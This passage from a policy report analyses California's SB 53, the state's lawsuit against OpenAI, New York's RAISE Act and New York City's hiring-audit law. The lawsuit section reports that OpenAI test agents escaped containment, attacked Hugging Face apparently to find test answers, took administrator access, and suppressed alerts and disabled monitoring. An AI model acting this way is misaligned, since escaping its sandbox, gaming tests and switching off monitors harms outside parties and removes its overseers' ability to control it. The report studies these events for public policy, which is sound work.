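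The approach depends on how well the state can verify what it hears, and SB 53 gives it few tools for that. Officials can read documents, review incident reports and listen to whistleblowers, but the act doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

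Several people behind the report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California Report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system the report discusses. The report discloses these moves and says each person finished working on it before moving. The moves don't make the report's argument wrong, and a state office needs staff who understand frontier models. But the same small group of specialists has helped design the policy, assess it and fill jobs at the companies and the agency it concerns, so an assessment by people outside that group would be valuable.

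Some critics find the law too weak. Moses notes that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves. The Hugging Face hack strengthened this criticism because the law is meant to warn officials of emerging dangers but did not require anyone to report the hack, which became public anyway.

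Other critics worry about the burden of regulation. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *AI and California's Future* (2026) warns that separate regulators for privacy, healthcare, insurance, finance and energy could impose inconsistent requirements on AI. That is a fair concern for a company whose products fall under all these regulators, but it has little to do with SB 53. The act covers only a few developers, accepts documents they already publish and overrides city rules on the same subject. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definitions, which also reduces the patchwork of rules that OpenAI feared in 2025. No good public estimate of compliance costs exists yet, so the claim that SB 53 has slowed innovation remains unproven.

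### Proposals to strengthen the law

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18, 2026, to develop tougher safety measures, reviving parts of SB 1047. The recommendations followed two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

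The recommendations would end SB 53's reliance on standards that developers write for themselves. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and keep verified plans for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

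In some respects this goes further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to turn off their models, and it focused on the largest ones. The new baseline standards would apply to every AI company. That could address Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models, but it could also burden companies whose products pose little risk.

The reversal suggests that industrial goals do not always crowd out safety. Those goals probably helped narrow California's rules in 2024 and 2025, when the governor pointed to the state's leading companies and lawmakers cut back the bill in response to opposition. California had the same interest in those companies in late 2026, but the governor backed stricter rules. By then the evidence of harm had changed, and at least one major developer was asking for more regulation. Industrial goals may therefore have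 delayed stronger rules without preventing them.

The recommendations do not amend SB 53, and most would require new legislation. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. Lawmakers could make it apply sooner by adding an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

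## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, using two general laws that are much older than the AI industry. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the hack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises BBC and Guardian reports. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

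### From the hack to the lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

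The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state says the incident took Hugging Face's security team two weeks of full-time work (Arntz, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, 2026). That is a serious burden for one company, but far below what SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

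OpenAI made the hack public on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". In a report on August 26, it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In September it described six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In early October, Boone writes, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

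Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued less than seven weeks later.

The state says OpenAI handed over little more in those weeks than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. The lawsuit gives Bonta a better way to resolve this disagreement, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order the other side to comply.

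### More than 80 incidents

The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that most cases were low in severity and had little or no impact. Both sides could be right, because "loss of control" might describe an agent that briefly opens a forbidden website as well as one that breaks into a hospital. The California Attorney General lists some serious cases, including attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. In another, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. But most of the incidents have no public description, and the state blames OpenAI for refusing to provide details.

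The number of tests OpenAI ran is also unclear. Eighty failures would be alarming in a thousand tests, but in several million they might reflect rare faults in a system that mostly works. Even a very low failure rate could be unacceptable if one failure can damage a power grid.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these incidents to the state, let alone to the public, so the gap between 80 and 27 doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke the law. The gap matters more if the company told people that it had disclosed everything, or that its tests were under control when it knew they were not.

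### What the state has to prove

The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The law covers much more than competition between companies. Prosecutors often use it to protect consumers, and they don't have to show that anyone lost money.

Some of the allegations concern deception. According to Arntz, the state alleges that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor its models' reasoning live in the relevant training and test environments. This may be the easiest part of the case to judge, because a court can compare the company's public statements with its records.

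Other allegations concern the testing itself. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had reached the internet, and tested models without the safeguards of its public versions. Developers have a good reason to remove safeguards when measuring the danger, because a model that refuses to hack anything can't show how well it could hack. The state's stronger claim is that OpenAI did not compensate for this with a more secure test environment.

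The second claim is public nuisance, which means interference with a right a whole community shares. The usual examples are physical, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, but the state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

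California courts have reached different results when prosecutors used nuisance law against whole product lines. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a trial judge rejected nuisance claims against makers of opioid painkillers. The lead paint case helps Bonta if he can prove that OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe. But the lead paint was in identifiable houses, while much of the danger from OpenAI's tests comes from attacks that have not happened.

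The state also has to persuade the judge that the danger continues. OpenAI will probably point to the changes it has made since July, but its October disclosure makes that argument harder, because monitoring offers little protection against agents that can turn it off.

#### Who decides what is safe enough

Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that Bonta compared AI to cars and toys at a press conference, saying that companies may not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. Bonta argued that the people behind a new technology are not above the law.

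Detailed safety standards exist for cars and toys, but no California statute specifies how securely a developer must contain an experimental AI model. A judge who ordered OpenAI to test safely would have to decide what that means, perhaps with less technical help than a regulator would have. OpenAI could also reasonably complain that nobody told it the standard in advance.

Bonta can partly avoid this problem by holding OpenAI to its own internal policies and public promises, which the state alleges it broke. A court could find this deceptive without deciding how every AI company should build a test environment, although an order about future testing would still need some standard.

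OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models staged similar attacks, according to Bot Mutiny. It is fair to question Bonta's priorities on this basis, but the reply is a weak legal defence because similar conduct by other companies doesn't excuse OpenAI's. Other companies' practices could still matter, because they would help a judge decide which precautions were feasible.

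On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same law as Bonta's suit but seeks only court orders, because private plaintiffs cannot collect the law's civil penalties.

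### Why the state used older laws

The cover page of the state's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, so the state does not appear to be suing directly under that law.

The lawsuit could still use SB 53 indirectly. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" conduct, prosecutors can treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. For example, a company that breaks a food safety rule may also have competed unfairly. The cover page doesn't rule out this use of SB 53, but the complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention the act, and neither do the reports of the suit by Boone, Xinhua and the news site CalMatters. So there is no clear evidence that Bonta relies on SB 53 at all.

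The act is a poor fit for this case. State officials had already said that the hack did not meet the act's reporting threshold. Its ban on misleading statements is also narrow, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice likely to deceive the public. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators deliberately wrote the Unfair Competition Law in "broad, sweeping" terms.

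The remedies also favour the older laws. SB 53's penalty section provides for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models. Under the two laws he chose, the state can ask for all of the following:

- an order to stop the alleged unlawful practices;
- an order to remove, or "abate", the public nuisance;
- civil penalties;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained;
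- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

Profits may be hard to calculate because nobody pays to use a model during testing, so the state would have to show how much of OpenAI's later income came from testing unsafely. The list also doesn't include compensation for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim for the time its staff lost.

The suit is evidence against the idea that industrial goals crowd out safety. OpenAI is one of California's most important AI companies, and the state sued it in its home city within four months of the hack. Bonta had also prepared for this kind of work by announcing plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

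An attorney general has to rely on older, broader laws when a new AI law is too narrow. Lobbying in 2025 only partly explains why the new law is so narrow, since even the stricter draft of SB 53 would not have required outside audits until 2030, too late to catch the problems in OpenAI's test environment.

### The 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta has another source of influence over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, so he had a say when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls. Both organizations are defendants in the new case.

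Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. OpenAI promised to stay in California as well, so the agreement served both the state's safety goals and its industrial goals.

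The complaint accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If Bonta proves this, he could argue that the directors also broke the condition about safety decisions. He might then seek changes to how OpenAI is run, which a case about deceptive statements would not normally bring about. OpenAI's promise to stay in California also makes it harder for the company to resist regulation by threatening to move to another state.

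This leverage is limited. The committee's power to halt a release would not have stopped the hack, because the models were still in testing. The complaint's cover page does not cite the agreement or charity law. For now, the agreement probably matters more to a possible settlement than to the claims before the court.

### How much OpenAI could have to pay

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation therefore equals the maximum for 200 violations of the older law by each of the two OpenAI defendants.

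The total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. The table uses the state's figures and assumes that the judge finds both defendants liable and imposes the maximum penalty for each violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Total for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
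| Each agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action by the attacking agents | 17,600 | $88 million |

These figures are illustrations, not predictions. If the state focuses on OpenAI's public statements, a court might count each statement as a violation, or each time the company sent one to a customer. If it counted 100,000 messages, the maximum penalty for both defendants would be $500 million.

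California courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a court counted each misleading communication as a separate violation under this law and a related one on false advertising. In 2022, an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation. However, judges have wide discretion and must consider the defendant's wealth and how serious and deliberate the misconduct was.

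SB 53's larger cap can therefore produce a smaller total penalty, because its violations are mostly rare events, such as failing to publish a document or report an incident. A developer that failed to report one incident would face a penalty of at most $1 million, however many people the incident affected.

Even $88 million might not deter a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change its testing would do more to prevent another hack, and could cost OpenAI far more if the changes delayed new models.

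### The case in court and the new bills

By November 17, neither the BBC nor the Guardian had reported that the court had ruled or that OpenAI had responded in court, according to Bot Mutiny. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's first response is not due before mid-December 2026. The company may ask the judge to dismiss some claims before anyone examines the evidence. The public nuisance claim is a likely target because it extends an old doctrine furthest.

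In December 2026 Bonta also backed newly announced California bills that include limits on computing power for self-improving AI, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. In the complaint, the state's lawyers warn that developers are rapidly pursuing this kind of self-improvement and call for adequate safeguards and oversight.

A limit on computing power would be a new kind of rule for California. SB 53 uses computing power only to decide which developers it covers. A cap would forbid some work and give companies a clearer standard than the general laws in the OpenAI case. Officials could check compliance partly by looking at chips and electricity use.

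A cap would be difficult to draft because lawmakers would have to decide when ordinary programming with AI tools becomes self-improvement, and because more efficient methods could let developers make the same progress with less computing power. It would also be a harder choice for the state than SB 53 was, because it could directly slow the research of California's leading AI companies. The legislature's new session opens on December 7, 2026, and both houses and the governor must approve the bills.

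## New York State's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but ended up closely resembling it. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill that banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and the rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York kept a much shorter incident-reporting deadline than California's and created an office that can write its own rules.

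### Three dates and two texts

Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025, and Hochul signed it unchanged on December 19. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will then pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It repealed the entire first version and replaced it with a new one.

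The table compares the June and December texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It also includes an earlier draft, because some of its safety rules were removed before the legislature voted.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amendment signed March 2026 |
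|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | None | None |
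| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty for each later violation | $30 million | $30 million | $3 million |

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that an AI model commits on its own. The amendment replaced it with California's "catastrophic risk", which starts at more than 50 casualties, so the law became stricter on this point.

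The first version was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The legislature had already passed the amendment by then, but Hochul did not sign it for another eight days. On paper, New York therefore seems to have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models for just over a week. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce the ban.

The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but changed which events developers must report. Under the first version, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting without a user's request. The event had to be clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The amended version uses California's definition, under which only certain kinds of deception count before someone is harmed.

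This change would probably have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's test models escaped and hacked Hugging Face. The models acted without a user's request and OpenAI's controls failed, so under the first version the company would arguably have had to tell New York within 72 hours of learning of the hack. California officials concluded that the hack did not meet their state's threshold, which New York has now copied. The ban on unsafe releases would not have prevented the hack, because it did not apply to a developer's own tests.

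The new coverage test is narrower than the first because, like California's, it misses well-funded companies with little revenue, and it may also miss developers in China, which often earn less than American ones, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). However, the amendment also gives smaller frontier developers the same basic duties as SB 53 does, again without penalties from the attorney general. The first version placed no duties on developers that had spent less than $100 million on computing.

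### Who asked for the changes

Hochul wanted the rewrite, and according to MultiState she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers refused to change it. City & State reported that her opening proposal was almost a copy of SB 53. In her approval memorandum, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She said the changes would include standardised criteria for the safety frameworks that developers publish.

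Hochul had a point that the bill was vague. It required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk, and a developer could not easily know in advance what a judge would accept, though courts routinely apply similar words in negligence cases. Vague wording is a reason to define the terms more clearly, but it does not explain why the highest penalties had to fall by 90%.

The bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, said in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Berman and Oberfield, lawyers in New York, attribute Hochul's changes to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties. It is still unclear which company asked for which change. Hochul may also have wanted to match California for her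 own reasons, such as making the law easier to defend or for companies to follow.

Lawmakers, not the governor, removed the annual audits and the whistleblower protections before the vote in June. Bores's office told MultiState that New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. That argument is reasonable because the labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has not broken the law. The audits had no similar substitute.

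The sponsors won back several points in the final negotiations. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but the sponsors got this cut to 72 hours. They also secured the new office and a requirement that frameworks describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, where California's law uses the word "approaches". New York's wording leaves less room for vague promises. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

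### What New York added

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within three days of discovering it, while California allows 15 days. New York's deadline can also start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Early reports will sometimes be incomplete or wrong, so the law lets developers amend them.

A developer that breaks the law repeatedly could also pay more in New York than in California. If it failed to report three incidents, the maximum penalty would be $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the maximum would have been $70 million.

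The largest addition is the office, which belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS). DFS regulates banks and insurers, so it has experience supervising large companies that handle sensitive information, and it charges them for the cost of that supervision. Its cybersecurity rules, in force since 2017, already give financial firms 72 hours to report an attack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that DFS may try to take a similar lead on AI.

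Under the amendment, the office has four main jobs besides receiving incident reports:

- It registers large frontier developers, which may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and three people whom officials can contact.
- It publishes a list of the developers that have registered, which California does not do.
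- It charges those developers for the cost of running the system.
- From January 2028 it must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law.

Unlike a licensing body, the office has no explicit power to turn a company down because its models are dangerous. In this respect, New York's registration system is much weaker than China's filing system. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register, without going to court. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company required to register. The attorney general could also seek a larger penalty, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

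The office also has more say over when large developers send their summaries of internal risks, which both states require every three months by default. A developer that wants to use a different schedule only has to inform California, but it needs the New York office's agreement.

### Why the power to make rules matters

The RAISE Act leaves many technical questions open. For example, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the act does not define that phrase. A company might retrain a model to make it much better at hacking and consider this a minor update. In California, the company first decides whether a change is substantial, and a court might correct it years later if the attorney general sues. New York's office could settle the question in advance, perhaps by treating any large gain on a hacking test as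 a substantial modification.

The fees also need a rule or a decision, because the law requires large developers to pay "pro rata" shares but doesn't define what the shares are based on. If the system cost $10 million a year and five companies registered, equal shares would be $2 million each, but if shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the total.

An office can also act faster than a legislature. Hochul and the sponsors had agreed on their changes by December 2025, yet the amendment did not become law until late March. New rules also take time, because the office must publish a proposal and consider comments on it (Davis Polk, 2026), but it does not need a majority in both houses each time the technology changes.

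The most important part of this power may be a clause that lets the office consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use it to make developers report escapes from test environments even if nobody was hurt, which would restore part of what the first version required. A developer might sue, arguing that lawmakers had deliberately limited reports to more serious incidents. New York courts sometimes strike down rules when they think an agency has made a decision that belongs to legislators, as the state's highest court did in 2014 with New York City's limit on large sugary drinks. The RAISE Act's clause is broad, so the office would have a good argument but might still lose.

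The office could not raise the maximum penalties by rule, and it probably could not bring back the ban on unsafe releases. The law also allows the office to make rules but does not require it to. A future governor who wanted to please AI companies could appoint officials who write lenient rules or none at all, which would attract much less attention than weakening the law itself.

### A weaker law or a common standard

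Hochul defended aligning with California as a way to create a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the coordination and said it wanted New York to be the best place to start and grow a technology company.

Under a common standard, a developer can use largely the same framework and transparency report in both states, which leaves its safety staff more time for other work. Shared definitions also make it easier for the states to compare reports. Matching laws partly address the White House's complaint, made to Newsday in September 2026, about a "patchwork of conflicting state laws".

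But a common standard did not require most of the cuts. A company can write one framework for two states even if one has higher fines, and it can obey a ban on unsafe releases in New York without breaking any rule in California. New York still departed from California's law by keeping the 72-hour deadline and adding registration, and Wiley calls the result "another unique state standard". The wish for a common standard explains the shared definitions and the contents of the framework well, but pressure from the industry seems a more likely cause of the lower penalties and the end of the ban.

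The law is weaker than the bill the legislature passed but clearly better than a veto, which was a real possibility. How much was lost also depends on how New York would have used the ban. Officials would have had to prove that a particular model created an unreasonable risk, probably against a company that knew far more about it than they did. The narrower definition of an incident may be the greater loss, because reports of near misses would have helped officials learn about these models.

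Industrial goals probably weakened New York's safety rules, as they had in California. But the state still set up a regulator with more power than California's, and that regulator may be able to undo some of the weakening.

### Preparing for January 2027

New York has spent the second half of 2026 setting up the bodies that will apply the law, including a new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). On September 21 Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at an AI security company. His background suits an office that will mostly check documents and deadlines, but DIGIT will also need staff who can judge whether a developer's risk assessment is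 technically sound.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit, which was still hiring staff. In September her office had publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development.

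There is no clear public figure for DIGIT's budget, and no public sign yet of draft rules. Because of the fees, the office does not have to depend on the legislature for all its money. The state is also spending on the industry's growth. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Hochul launched an AI research centre at a state university in Binghamton with $55 million in funding.

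The law lets DIGIT share its reports with other governments while keeping them confidential. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California could then learn of an incident up to 12 days before its own reporting deadline.

Hochul has said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI models. DIGIT might be able to require companies to disclose whether they have one, but requiring them to build one would probably take a new law.

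## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Local Law 144 has required outside audits of some hiring software in New York City since July 2023. The law concerns discrimination in hiring, not catastrophic risk, and its duties fall on employers and employment agencies rather than AI developers. It is still useful to compare with the state frontier laws because it requires a third-party audit, which lawmakers in California and New York State cut from their bills. Researchers and government auditors have also had several years to see how it works in practice.

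The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was due to begin enforcing it in January 2023, but held two rounds of public comment on its detailed rules and did not start until July 5.

### What an employer must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion, if it uses AI or statistics to score, rank, classify or recommend them. The law can cover a program that ranks CVs by predicted fit, but it does not cover a spreadsheet or a junk email filter.

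An employer that wants to use such a tool has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either.
- The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool.
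- The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the qualities the tool will assess and explain how to ask for a different process.

The employer does not have to offer a different process, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to look for another job.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one such tool every day for a year could owe about $547,000 if the city counted one violation a day, plus any fines for failing to notify applicants.

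Most employers rent hiring software from developers, which have no duties under the law. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over a developer based elsewhere.

### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool picks 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for interview, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. When a tool scores people instead of picking them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

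The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but need not calculate them by age or disability. The table shows part of an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), in which a tool screens CVs and schedules interviews.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
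|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the full example, only the Native American women fall below that line. The auditor could leave out their ratio, because the rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exception has a statistical basis, since picking just one more of these 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But it also gives the smallest minorities the least protection from the audit. The auditor must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for a group it leaves out, so a determined reader could work out the ratio.

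Pooling data from different jobs can also hide bias. Suppose a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. In each job, the less favoured sex is selected at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. In the combined figures, the tool picks 75 of 200 people of each sex, so the ratio is 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

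The law sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the tool after publishing that figure. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, so a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

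The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the department's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Two companies that use the same program to rank applicants may have different duties under the law. A company that interviews the 20 people with the highest scores must have the program audited. A company that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can plausibly say that the law does not apply, because the score counts for no more than any other factor, even though it can decide half of the result. The city might reply that a low score sometimes overrules the recruiter, but it would first have to find out how the company makes its decisions.

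An employer doesn't have to tell the city that it considered whether the law applies to its software, and the city keeps no central collection of audits. If a company's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study run with students at Cornell University, calls this situation "null compliance".

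### The study of 391 employers

For the Cornell study, 155 students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, drawn at random from a longer list mainly of organisations that hire Cornell graduates. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

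| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers such as shops or warehouses may act differently.

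Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of those answers were probably right, but the researchers had no way to check them. The study therefore does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked surprisingly good, but employers may have published mainly their favourable audits. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

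Public audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

The law changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can also be biased and nobody has to audit them.

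### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the state Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, as Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data they used and the way employers posted the results. The city has not confirmed the violations, and one company could account for several of them.

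The sample probably makes compliance look better than it is. The city took the 32 names from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had already published audits, so the review did not cover companies that had published nothing. The city missed most of the problems even among these 32 companies, which were at least trying to comply.

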